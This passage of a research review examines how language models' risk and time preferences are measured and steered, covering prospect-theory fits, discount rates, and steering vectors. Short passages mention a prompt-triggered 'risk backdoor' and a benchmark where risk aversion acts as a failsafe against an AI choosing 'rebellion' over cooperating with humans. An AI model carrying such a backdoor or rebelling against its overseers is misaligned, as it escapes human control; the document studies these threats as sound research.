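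Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, allowed up to 1,024 tokens and got the opposite result. They compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles, such as an 80% chance of $5,000 against a sure $3,500. Each pair appeared as gains and as losses, in both orders, and with three different requests for an explanation. Sometimes the prompt stated the probabilities, and sometimes it listed 20 or 100 past payoffs instead. This made 324 questions, which each model answered ten times.

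They then fitted a four-parameter version of prospect theory: the exponent of the value curve, the strength of probability weighting, and separate sensitivities for gains and losses. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual choice rates on held-out data, for pairs of related models.

| Chat / reasoning model | Chat, stated | Reasoning, stated | Chat, history | Reasoning, history |
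|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct / Math | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct / Thinking | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct / Think | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-Chat / R1 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 / GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

The human participants, treated as one group, scored 0.79 with stated probabilities and 0.53 with histories. Reasoning models were thus more predictable than people, while chat models were mostly less predictable.

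The chat models also changed their choices when the order of the options changed, when gains became losses, and when the prompt asked for an explanation, while the leading reasoning models hardly changed theirs. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to training for mathematical reasoning. In the Olmo family, where they could test checkpoints from each stage of training, chat and reasoning models already differed after the first stage of fine-tuning, and later stages had no systematic effect.

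But a fit can predict choices well without having the right curve. The fitted exponent is 0.85 for Qwen2.5-Math and 1.33 for Olmo-3-7B-Think, which would make the first risk averse and the second risk seeking if the exponent alone determined risk attitude. Yet their choices with stated probabilities correlate at 0.98 or more. Both sets of parameters, including the probability weighting, predict the choice with the higher expected value in all three pairs of gambles, and so does a straight line. The fits describe models that calculate expected values and almost never err, and the three pairs cannot show how such models would trade expected value against risk.

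The human estimates are no more reliable. The more usual form of prospect theory, which has one sensitivity parameter and a loss-aversion factor, gave an exponent of 0.04 for the human group, which implies extreme risk aversion. A version with separate sensitivities for gains and losses gave 0.87, although both fitted about equally well. Ge and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to gambles with only losses, which cannot be used to separate loss aversion from sensitivity. They advise against treating the fitted values as precise.

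### Words in place of numbers

If a model has a risk attitude, that attitude should stay the same when the wording of a question changes. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 35 pairs of gambles that economists had designed to study prospect theory in Vietnamese villages. They sampled each choice 256 times and told the open models to answer without reasoning. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash were allowed to reason but not to calculate expected values.

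A fit counted as reliable if its predicted choice rates were off by at most 20 percentage points on average and its McFadden's R², which measures improvement over coin-flip predictions, was at least 0.10. Five of the seven models had reliable fits. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did not, with average errors of 33 and 26 points respectively. The Llama result agrees with Wang, Li and Chen, who found that prospect theory's value function predicted only 56% of choices.

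A model can pass even when the formula explains little of the variation in its choices. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the smallest error, under 5 points, but its R² was only 0.12. Even an accurate formula gets an R² that low when the choices are noisy, roughly as if the model picked its favored option 70% of the time. The fit also put the model's loss aversion at 0.01, the lowest value allowed, which would mean that losses barely affect its choices.

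The choice formula in this study has no sensitivity parameter either, so the exponent reflects both noise and curvature. With prizes of up to $1,700, an exponent near 1 would make most choices nearly certain. A noisy model therefore gets a low exponent whether or not it is risk-averse, so the fitted values of 0.43 to 0.60 are weak evidence of risk aversion.

Before replacing the numerical probabilities with words, Wang, Lin and colleagues measured what percentage each model treated as equivalent to each word. They offered the model a choice between a stated percentage chance of $100 and, for example, a "likely" chance of $100, and looked for the percentage at which it chose each option half the time. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, "somewhat unlikely" was equivalent to 22% and "probable" to 55%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 29% and 71%, close enough to replace 30% and 70% in the original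 gambles. Smaller models gave stranger results. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "likely" was equivalent to 5% and "very unlikely" to 18%.

The fitted preferences changed even where the words matched the numbers well. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the most stable of the five open models, loss aversion was 1.21 with numbers and ranged from 0.95 to 2.01 depending on which options used words. In Mistral-7B, it was 0.57 with numbers and ranged from 0.01 to 2.26 with words. When both options used words, the two models that had failed the reliability test passed it, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct failed. The way a prompt expresses the odds can therefore affect whether a model appears to have a prospect-theory curve.

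### Which models have a risk curve

Broader surveys found more evidence of stable preferences. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), prospect theory best described eight of the nine models, with prediction accuracies between 73% and 95%. Loss aversion stayed close to 1, ranging from 0.88 to 1.59, whereas it is typically around 2 in people. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) used menus of investments, each with a stated average return and standard deviation. Every model was risk averse, and their choices depended on the returns and risks but not on irrelevant features of the menu. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), five of six models kept nearly the same ranking from cautious to bold across three tasks. A stable ranking is a weaker finding than a stable curve, though, because every model's risk attitude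 could change a great deal between tasks without changing the ranking.

A curve can also be stable because the model ignores information that should affect its choices. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, had two chat models play 400 invented people. Asked directly, the Llama model classed 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men as risk averse. When it chose between gambles and sure amounts on their behalf, the fitted exponent for gains was 1.22 for both sexes. An exponent above 1 implies risk seeking. Wang, Lin and colleagues, however, fitted an exponent of 0.59 for a slightly newer Llama of the same size.

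Reasoning models with room to calculate have the clearest risk curves, and those curves are close to a straight line. Risk curves poorly fit the choices of base models and of reasoning models that must answer at once. Small chat models fall in between. Some are predictable on one set of gambles, but the type of curve and even the direction of the risk attitude can change with how researchers ask. An experiment that steers a small chat model needs a baseline fitted on the experiment's own gambles and prompts, because a published value for the same model may not apply.

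### Discount rates from a questionnaire

Early studies of time preference found models less patient than people. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) offered models a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger sum later, at annual interest rates from 5% to 200%. GPT-3.5 preferred the earlier payment regardless of the rate. GPT-4 responded to the rate but still discounted later payments more steeply than people do. It became more patient when it had to explain its choice.

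Newer models look very patient on the same kind of question. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used the Kirby questionnaire, which has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one after some days or months. Psychologists use the answers to estimate the hyperbolic discount rate k, with delays counted in days. The estimate was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, compared with 0.013 for a human control group. At the human rate, $100 in 30 days is worth $72 today, compared with $93 at Qwen3-4B's rate.

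This patience disappeared when Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the amounts. For each of the 27 questions, they varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the answer flipped. Qwen3-4B had a flip point in 26 questions, with a median k of 0.018, which makes it slightly less patient than people. Across models and conditions, flip points often differed by a factor of 100 or more from the values the theory predicted. If a model had a single discount curve, both methods should have given about the same k.

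When the models reasoned before answering, the number of questions with a flip point fell from 26 to 10 in Qwen3 4B and rose from 8 to 12 in Qwen3 8B. The 4B model often took the immediate money whatever the alternative, and once chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing the need for cash. Its mean k still fell from 0.076 to 0.043, because the average excludes questions without a flip point, including those where the model was most impatient.

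Told to answer as a heroin patient, the 8B model with reasoning chose the later sum in 22 of the 27 original questions. Real heroin patients discount about twice as steeply as the control group, but the model wrote about recovery and self-control. It chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately, a dominated option under any discount curve. The 4B model's written reasoning sometimes had little to do with its answer. Offered $47 today or $924 in 160 days, the model took the $47. When the later sum was $925, it gave almost the same argument for taking the money now but chose to wait.

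Reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem in other models either. In most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested, including several that reason before answering, the fitted probability of waiting did not vary with the delay and the extra money as discounting requires. Instructions can still change the choices. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when prompted to favor the future.

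### A deadline that only one option can meet

Discount rates are a matter of taste, so a high or low k is not a mistake. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore added a test with a right answer. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a sum from $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most of the 960 prompts also gave a deadline for the result. If the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

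Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a reasoning stage, chose the ten-year option in 47% to 53% of these cases because it almost always took whichever option came first. When the order was swapped, it chose the same option in at most 6% of pairs. Its choices would therefore look random if an experimenter pooled the two orders, but would suggest a strong time preference if the experimenter used only one. The original Qwen3-4B did worse, choosing the ten-year option 82% of the time with a two-year deadline.

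In 95% to 100% of cases, several frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose the option that could pay out. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models only follow a rule of thumb, since they switch abruptly from the smaller sum to the larger one when the deadline reaches ten years. But the larger sum arrives at exactly ten years, so correct reasoning would produce the same switch. Varying the delivery date would distinguish between the two explanations.

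A model can pass the deadline test without having a stable time preference. With no deadline in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which failed the deadline test, chose the ten-year option at least 92% of the time in either order.

Even that consistency is weak evidence about the model's discount curve. Its choices barely changed between rewards of $100,000 and $500,000, and always waiting for $100,000 is compatible with any constant discount rate below about 18% a year. The choices also conflict with the questionnaire results. At the k of 0.0025 measured for Qwen3-4B, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 today and $100,000 in ten years about $9,900, so the model should have taken the smaller sum. Both versions of Qwen3-4B chose the $100,000 more than 90% of the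 time. The larger stakes, which lower discount rates in people, could explain part of the gap. But for these small models, a rate measured with one set of questions does not predict the answers to another. GPT-5.4 is a better candidate for a fitted curve because its choices varied with the reward. It waited 62.5% of the time for $100,000 and always for $300,000 or more.

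## Steering single gambles

Zhu and colleagues built a steering vector from the choices that Gemma-2-9B made between gambles, then tested it on other gambles, ratings of everyday risks and free text. They report that it shifted all three as intended. The experiment is good evidence that a vector can change risky choices, but much weaker evidence that it changed the model's utility curve, because a general bias toward gambling could produce most of the same results.

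The paper appeared in May 2025. Princeton University (2026) lists it among the posters its researchers presented at the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting in Rio de Janeiro. The conference abstract repeats the 2025 abstract almost word for word and has the same conclusion, but it uses the term "self-alignment" for the method, which was already in the body of the 2025 paper.

### A map of preferences from 3,000 choices

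Every gamble used to build the vector pays $100, $50 or nothing. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each gamble is a point in a triangle whose corners are a sure $100, a sure $50 and a sure $0. The model's 3,000 choices form a walk through this triangle. Each choice is between the current gamble and a new one, and the walk moves to the new gamble if the model chooses it. The two gambles are labeled A and B in the prompt, and the model is told to answer with one letter and no reasoning.

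The model is assumed to switch to a new gamble with a probability equal to that gamble's attractiveness, π, divided by the sum of both gambles' π. This is called the Barker acceptance rule, and it keeps the share of time the model holds each gamble proportional to π. For example, suppose there are only two gambles, x with a π of 1 and y with a π of 3, and the model holds x a quarter of the time. It switches from x to y with probability 0.75, so 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, of steps go from x to y. It holds y three quarters of the time and switches back with probability 0.25, so about 19% of steps also go from y to x. The two flows cancel, and the shares stay at one quarter and three quarters. The same balance holds for every pair of gambles in the triangle, provided the experimenter draws the new gambles evenly.

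The Barker rule is the logistic choice formula without a bias term, with ln π in place of the scaled utility τU. A map of how often the model keeps each gamble is therefore also a map of utility, but only if the model doesn't favor one answer letter. If the options were in random order and the model often chose "A" regardless of the gamble, the map would understate the differences in utility between gambles.

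Suppose a chooser follows expected utility theory and assigns a utility of 1 to $100, 0 to $0 and *a* to $50. If we take some probability away from the $50 prize, the chooser stays indifferent when a fraction *a* of it goes to $100 and the rest goes to $0. That fraction is 50% for a risk-neutral chooser and 71% for one with a square-root utility curve. For a given chooser, it is the same everywhere in the triangle, so the lines that connect equally attractive gambles are straight and parallel. Changing the curvature of the utility curve tilts all the lines together. Under prospect theory, the lines bend and fan out.

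Gemma's map matched neither pattern. Zhu and colleagues suggest that theories of human choice may not apply to language models, and that researchers may need new ones. They compared the maps by eye and drew the prospect theory map with a single set of parameters (an exponent of 0.88 and a γ of 0.52), so fitted parameters might have produced a closer match. But if Gemma has no utility curve, a steering vector could at most make the model choose as if it had acquired one, and showing that would require fitting a utility curve to the steered choices.

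### From the map to a vector

To connect the map to the model's internals, Zhu and colleagues asked Gemma for a single word expressing how much each gamble g appealed, and recorded the activations h(g). To predict the gamble's density d(g) on the map, their Lasso regression chooses the coefficients w that minimise

Σ (d(g) − w · h(g))² + κ Σ |wⱼ|.

The second term penalises large coefficients. Without it, the regression could fit noise, because Gemma's residual stream has 3,584 entries. Zhu and colleagues ran a separate regression at each layer, so each layer has its own vector.

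One of the two rival vectors came from certainty equivalents, obtained by telling the model that it had $100 and asking for the most it would pay to play each gamble. The other came from contrasting 20 risk words with 19 safety words. Directions can also be built from behaviour in other tasks, such as the card-task choices used in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026).

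Risk attitude makes little difference to a map of this kind. For gambles spread evenly over the triangle, the expected utilities of a risk-neutral chooser and a square-root chooser correlate at 0.97. Even those of a square-root chooser and a risk-seeking chooser with u(x) = x² correlate at 0.87. So a regression that predicts the map well has mostly learned which gambles have good odds. A better target for the regression would be the part of the map that expected value does not explain.

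If the map and the certainty equivalents measured the same attitude to gambles, the two regressions should give similar vectors. The correlation between the vectors was −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 25 and 0.64 at layer 41. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as convergence in the later layers. Lasso also tends to pick arbitrarily among entries that carry the same information, so the vectors may agree more than their correlations suggest. Still, in most of the model's layers, two reasonable measures of its attitude to gambles gave quite different vectors.

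### The four-gamble test

The test used the four gambles whose predicted shifts appear above, two over gains and two over losses. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of a vector by its steerability, the average difference in the probability of gambling between a positive and a negative dose of the same size:

S = (1/4) Σ [P(risky | dose +α) − P(risky | dose −α)].

S compares doses of opposite sign, so noise alone leaves it near zero, but a bias that changes sign with the dose makes it high.

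The doses ranged up to 900 in either direction and were tried at different layers. The best layer was 39 or 41 of the model's 42, depending on the vector. Both vectors built from behaviour changed the choices substantially, while the word-based vector had only a weak effect.

That weak effect is poor evidence about contrastive vectors in general, because the word lists are badly matched to the task. "Loss" is one of the risk words and "gain" one of the safety words, so the vector points partly from gains to losses, and half the gambles in the test involve losses. Many of the other risk words, such as "danger", "hazard" and "peril", describe threats, while only a few, such as "gamble" and "daring", describe deliberate risk-taking. Steering a model toward the concept of danger might well make it more careful. A fairer test would have contrasted answers that accept gambles with answers that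 refuse them.

The four gambles also can't show the shape of a utility curve. A chooser who doesn't distort probabilities takes the 80% chance of $4,000 over the sure $3,000 if the exponent of the value function is above 0.78, and takes the 5% chance of $100 over the sure $5 if it is above 1. The loss gambles have the same two thresholds with the choices reversed. If the chooser never errs, the four choices therefore show only whether the exponent is below 0.78, between 0.78 and 1, or above 1. Choice probabilities carry more information, but estimating an exponent, a weighting parameter, a sensitivity and a bias would use all four, leaving none to check the fit.

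Averaging the four gambles makes this worse, because shifts from a new utility exponent partly cancel in S, while shifts from a bias do not. Picking the layer with the highest S therefore favors layers where the vector acts like a bias, even if it acts more like a new exponent at another layer.

The prompt could also allow an even simpler bias, toward the answer "A". In the published example, the gamble is option A and the sure amount is option B. If the order never changed, a vector that made the model more likely to answer "A" would be indistinguishable from one that made it more risk-seeking.

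Zhu and colleagues compared their three vectors with one another but not with random vectors. The word-based vector is a partial substitute, since its weak effect suggests that an arbitrary vector would not have a strong one. But a single comparison vector is not enough, especially after a search over layers. Random vectors have an average steerability of zero, but each will favor gambling at some layers by chance, and the best of many layers could show a large effect. Running the same search with many random vectors and comparing the best results would address this problem. Choosing the layer on some gambles and testing it on others would also help.

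A replication on the smaller Gemma-2-2B did not reproduce the effect on choices. The unsteered model took the gamble every time in all four cases, and the vectors had a negligible effect at most. Zhu and colleagues call this a ceiling effect. A ceiling explains why positive doses could not increase gambling, but negative doses could still have reduced it. The vectors may have changed the log-odds without bringing them near zero, or they may have had no real influence on this model's choices. No exponent makes gambling the better option in both the large gain and the large loss, so the smaller model's choices looked like a bias even before steering.

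### Steering close to the output

Layers 39 and 41 leave the model little opportunity to combine the vector with the dollar amounts in the prompt. After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream h by its root-mean-square size r and computes a score for each token. Let g be the difference between the output weights for "A" and "B". The log-odds of answering "A" are then ℓ = g · h / r. If a vector αv enters after the last layer and changes the size of the stream to r′, the new log-odds are

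ℓ′ = (r / r′) ℓ + α (g · v) / r′.

This formula leaves out Gemma's cap on very high scores. The first term multiplies the old log-odds by a factor, which changes sensitivity, and the second adds a nearly constant bias. If v is at right angles to h and αv is as long as h, the factor is 0.71, so the model loses almost 30% of its sensitivity. The amounts and probabilities in the prompt can affect either change only by altering the length or angle of h. Steering at this point therefore adds almost purely bias and noise, and can't systematically bend a utility curve.

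The few layers after layer 39 could make the vector's effect depend on the prompt. *Interim research report: mechanisms of awareness* shows that a fixed vector can have such an effect in Gemma 3 models. A single trained vector reproduced a "risk backdoor", in which a model takes risks when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. However, that vector was trained to have a conditional effect, and the vectors of Zhu and colleagues were not. The baseline that Dong and colleagues used for yes-or-no questions would be a good check here. If adding a constant to the score of "A" reproduced the steered choices, utility would not be needed to explain them.

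### Rated risks and written opinions

The ratings are better evidence for a general effect, because the answers are numbers and a preference for answering "A" can't explain them. Zhu and colleagues asked the model to rate 150 activities from 1 (not at all risky) to 7 (extremely risky). The activities covered money, health, sports, ethics and social life, and included betting on horses, bungee jumping and passing off someone else's work as one's own. They read the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "7" and measured how the ratings differed between positive and negative steering.

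The best layer for steering was earlier for ratings than for choices. In the 2B model, where steering did change the ratings, the best layer for them was 15 of 26 for both behaviour-built vectors and 3 for the word-based one. The relative depth was similar in the 9B model. Zhu and colleagues liken this to evidence that people perceive a situation before they decide what to do. The difference also weakens the claim of transfer, because each layer has its own vector and they chose the best layer again for the ratings, so the vector that changed the ratings was not the one that changed the choices.

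In their summary, they say that both behaviour-built vectors consistently outperformed the word-based one. The rating tests support this for the vector built from the map, in both models and at both signs of the dose. The vector built from certainty equivalents beat the word-based vector only at positive doses in the 9B model, and did worse in the other three cases. The advantage therefore seems to come from using the map rather than from building vectors from behaviour in general.

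The ratings also seem to have moved by a nearly uniform amount. At positive doses in the 9B model, a paired test between the map-based and word-based vectors gave t = 88.95 over the 150 activities. Dividing t by √150 gives an average difference of about 7.3 times the standard deviation of the differences across activities, so the extra shift was almost as large for plagiarism as for bungee jumping. A general change in how the model perceives risk could produce this pattern, particularly if its unsteered ratings were all similar, but so could a push toward one end of the scale regardless of the activity. Asking the model to rate safety instead of risk would distinguish the two explanations, because a push toward low numbers would then make every activity look more dangerous.

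To test steering on free text, Zhu and colleagues had the model complete sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam", adding the vector at the final layer. With a positive dose of the map-based vector, phrases like "slightly risky" and "a minor offense" became more common. With a negative dose, the model more often wrote "wrong" or "never right". These phrases express leniency and disapproval at least as much as attitudes to risk. Some of the published examples also contradict the intended effect. With the vector from certainty equivalents, the model steered toward risk aversion called riding a motorcycle "absolutely amazing", while the one steered toward risk seeking called it rewarding but risky.

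### Less fear of risk, or more hope of winning

A rating of how risky something is depends partly on how likely harm seems, so a vector that lowers the ratings may have changed the model's beliefs instead of its preferences. In the four-gamble test, a model that treated wins as more likely and losses as less likely than stated would find all four gambles more attractive. A bias toward gambling would have the same effect, so the average over the four gambles can't distinguish it from optimism, and neither requires a change in the model's utility curve.

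*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows how much a belief-like quantity can affect choices. Gemma 3 27B could answer a question or abstain, and the researchers steered it with a vector for confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence dose and on 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence dose. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, so it was more willing to answer without knowing more. An observer who saw only the choices might conclude that the model had become more tolerant of mistakes. However, the vector reflected a tendency to abstain as well as belief, because it contrasted cases by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining.

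Zhu and colleagues' ratings cannot replace asking the steered model to estimate its chance of winning, because they concern activities without stated odds and use a different layer.

### Steering toward a known curve

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) used a much wider range of gambles and set a target curve in advance. They want risk aversion to serve as a failsafe. Their theory is that a risk-averse AI with bad goals would prefer a safe deal with humans to a risky rebellion. Developers can only train this attitude with small stakes, so they made models cautious at low stakes and tested them at far higher ones. At astronomical stakes, the unsteered Qwen3-8B chose the safe "Cooperate" option about 2% of the time. Activation steering raised this to 39%, and three kinds of fine-tuning raised it to between 52%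 and about 70%.

Steering can thus make a model more cautious at stakes very different from those used to build the vector. However, according to a workshop abstract of the same paper, steering performed poorly on Qwen and Gemma models and better on Llama.

The target is the utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), with x in dollars. As Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, a chooser with this utility function values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38, so it takes the gamble over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by the same factor and leaves the choices unchanged, so there is no need to decide how wealthy a language model is.

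The safe option can still be the right answer for reasons unrelated to the curve. One of the benchmark's medium-stakes questions gives the model $70,000 and offers two gambles:

| Option | Chance of losing $70,000 | Otherwise wins | Expected value | Certainty equivalent on the target curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 14% | $28,000 | $14,280 | −$69,803 |
| Rebel | 22% | $890,000 | $678,800 | −$69,849 |

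On the target curve, both options are nearly as bad as losing everything for certain, and the prizes hardly matter. The safe option is better only because it has the smaller chance of ruin. A model that always minimized the chance of ruin would get this question right without any utility curve, so a 39% cooperation rate doesn't show that the steered model follows the target curve even some of the time.

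The benchmark includes questions that test for excessive caution. The target curve values a 75% chance of $600 at about $138, so a model that follows it should take that gamble over a sure $5, while a model with a strong bias against gambling would refuse. Dhoot and colleagues added gambles close to the point of indifference, which test whether a model has the right degree of risk aversion. They used training instead of steering, but steering could lead to the same problem they found. Their trained version of Gemma-4-31B became much more likely to choose the safe option on the original benchmark, but it was too cautious on every question near the indifference point.

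Scoring a steered model's choices against a target curve can show that the model misses the target, but not which curve, if any, its choices follow. To find out, researchers need to estimate the curvature from the steered choices, as Tak and colleagues did with emotion vectors.

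## Steering with emotion directions and fitting the curves

In most experiments, frightened people gamble less and angry people gamble more. Tak and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models by steering them toward emotions and fitting economic curves to their choices. Fear vectors made their main model, Qwen3-4B, gradually more cautious, but it still took good offers more often than bad ones. A curved utility function would have this effect, but their gambles can't distinguish it from distorted probabilities. Some of the change in how the model treats losses also looks like a simple bias against gambling.

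### Emotional prompts and emotion vectors

Tak and colleagues induced each emotion in two ways. One is a prompt with instructions to pretend to be a person with that emotion and a list of things such a person might feel. For fear, these include feeling unsafe and expecting the worst. An adverb sets the emotion's strength, from very low to very high.

To build an emotion vector, the researchers trained a probe to separate emotional from neutral comments in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled by emotion. They scaled the probe's weights to unit length and added the resulting vector to the activations at layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-4B, at doses of up to 45. In the main experiments, they steered every token the model generated, including its reasoning.

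The method comes from *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of making models express emotions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt with examples produced the target emotion in 85% of open-ended answers at medium strength and 87% at high strength, so changing the adverb that set the strength made little difference. With a vector added at two middle layers instead, raising the dose from 3 to 5 increased the share from 50% to 75% but lowered fluency from 4.8 to 4.3 on a five-point scale. Adding vectors at every layer could make the text nearly nonsensical.

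Tak and colleagues picked layers and doses with the same procedure, which balances emotional tone against text quality. Zhu and colleagues instead searched for the layer with the largest effect on gambling. Anthropic (2026) found that representations of emotion concepts also causally influence the outputs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model.

### Coherence before and after steering

In expected utility theory, a chooser has a utility curve only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Tak and colleagues wrote a test for each axiom.

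| Axiom | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The chooser can compare any two options | Ask twice with the order swapped and look for the same answer |
| Transitivity | A chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Ask about all three pairs |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse option is exactly as good as the one in between | Raise the chance of the better prize in steps and look for a single switch |
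| Independence | Mixing both options with the same third option does not change which is better | Ask before and after the mixing |

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. Tak and colleagues concluded that the choices of non-reasoning models are too incoherent for a utility curve to mean much, and based their main estimates on Qwen3-4B with reasoning.

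They then repeated the tests with anger, joy, sadness and fear, at vector doses from 25 to 45 and at each prompt strength. Averaged over the emotions, both methods lowered the score modestly, and stronger steering lowered it more.

A high score doesn't rule out strange preferences, though. In the published example for independence, one option is a 67% chance of $30 and the other is a 67% chance of $20, and both pay $10 otherwise. The first is better under any utility curve that rises with money, so even a chooser who badly distorts probabilities would pass. Similarly, a chooser who refuses every gamble until the better prize is certain violates continuity but still passes the continuity test, because they switch exactly once.

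### Gambles over gains

In the main test, the model chooses between a sure amount of $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a chance of a larger prize. The eight probabilities range from 30% to 70%, and the gamble's expected value is 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount, which makes 320 combinations. The wording and order of the options vary, and the model must repeat the text of its choice instead of giving a letter, so a preference for "A" or for the first option can't explain the results.

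The model always outputs its most probable token, so asking the same question twice gives the same answer. In this experiment, a choice probability is the share of different questions on which the model gambles. Choice noise therefore means inconsistency between questions, such as an answer that changes with the wording.

Without steering, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble as soon as the gamble had the higher expected value. The table shows how steering with the fear direction changed its choices.

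| Measure | Unsteered | Fear vector | Fear prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to expected value | Sharp switch near equality | Fewer gambles, but more as offers improve | Almost no gambling |
| Utility exponent ρ | About 1 | Falls from about 0.95 to 0.8 as the dose rises | Lower and unstable |
| Probability weighting | Close to none | Small and moderate chances count for less | Even high chances count for little |
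| Loss aversion λ | About 1 | Rises to about 1.5 | Often impossible to estimate |

ρ is the exponent in the utility function u(x) = x^ρ. When ρ is 0.95, a 50% chance of winning $100 is worth about $48, and when ρ is 0.8, it is worth $42. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study valued the same gamble at $36, so even the stronger fear vectors left the model less cautious than an ordinary person. At still higher steering strengths, the model's choices became less sensitive to expected value.

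Fear prompts nearly stopped the model from gambling, even when they described the fear as mild. Anger prompts made it take gambles worth less than the sure amount. Tak and colleagues consider the prompt effects exaggerated compared with human behaviour, but the test can't show this for gains, because many ordinary people would also refuse nearly all the gambles. No gamble is worth much more than 15% above the sure amount, so a chooser with an exponent below about 0.7 would refuse all of them. An error-free chooser with the median parameters from Tversky and Kahneman would take fewer than a dozen of the 320.

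### Curved utility or distorted probabilities

For probability weighting, Tak and colleagues used a function devised by the economist Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

When α and β both equal 1, w(p) = p, so the chooser does not distort probabilities. A higher β makes every chance of winning count for less. A higher α lowers the weight of small chances and raises that of large ones.

A chooser is indifferent between a sure amount S and a chance p of a prize G when w(p) · G^ρ = S^ρ. Taking logarithms gives

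ln(G/S) = (β/ρ) · (−ln p)^α.

The indifference points depend only on the ratio β/ρ, so lowering ρ from 1 to 0.8 has exactly the same effect on them as raising β from 1 to 1.25. Every gamble in this test has a single prize and otherwise pays nothing, and no number of such gambles can separate β from ρ using indifference points alone. The amount of noise at different stakes might help separate them, but only if the assumed noise formula is right. Gambles with two different prizes would work better.

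The fall in ρ under fear vectors is thus good evidence that the model became more cautious about gains, but not that the value it placed on extra money fell faster as the amounts grew. The model may instead have become more pessimistic about winning, which would be closer to a change in belief than in preference.

The fitted α is more informative, because no value of ρ can have the same effect as a change in α. Both α and β rose with the dose of the fear vector. If both reached 1.2, for example, a 30% chance would count as 22%, while a 70% chance would still count as about 71%. Setting the utility curvature ρ to 0.8 instead would also make the 30% chance count as 22%, but it would lower the 70% chance to 64%. Tak and colleagues found that fear vectors mostly reduced the weight of small and moderate chances, so utility curvature is unlikely to explain the whole effect. People, by contrast,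 usually give small chances too much weight.

### Losses and the entry fee

To measure loss aversion, Tak and colleagues offered coin flips that win G dollars on heads and lose L dollars on tails. Both amounts ranged from $5 to $14, and the model could accept the flip or take nothing. They fitted a logistic formula:

P(accept) = σ(c₀ + c₁G − c₂L).

The model is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens at

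G(L) = −c₀/c₁ + (c₂/c₁) · L.

This line separates the flips the model accepts from those it refuses. Its slope, c₂/c₁, is the loss-aversion factor λ, the amount by which the required gain rises for each extra dollar of possible loss. The intercept, −c₀/c₁, is a fixed additional gain required regardless of the size of the loss, which Tak and colleagues call an "entry fee". The table gives the gain a model would need to accept each flip if it had only an entry fee or only loss aversion.

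| Possible loss | λ = 1 with a $3 entry fee | λ = 1.5 with no fee |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $8 | $7.50 |
| $9 | $12 | $13.50 |
| $100 | $103 | $150 |

With the entry fee, the model is noticeably reluctant to accept small flips but almost neutral about large ones. With the higher λ, it requires a possible gain of 1.5 times the possible loss, whatever the stakes. Only the second pattern is loss aversion in the sense of prospect theory. The entry fee comes from the intercept c₀, which plays the same role as the constant bias b in the logistic choice formula. A general reluctance to accept gambles would therefore produce a positive intercept.

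Offering coin flips with nothing to lose would be a good way to distinguish an entry fee from loss aversion. A model with a $3 entry fee would turn down a flip that wins either $2 or nothing, even though refusing is a dominated choice, while a model with λ = 1.5 and no fee would accept it.

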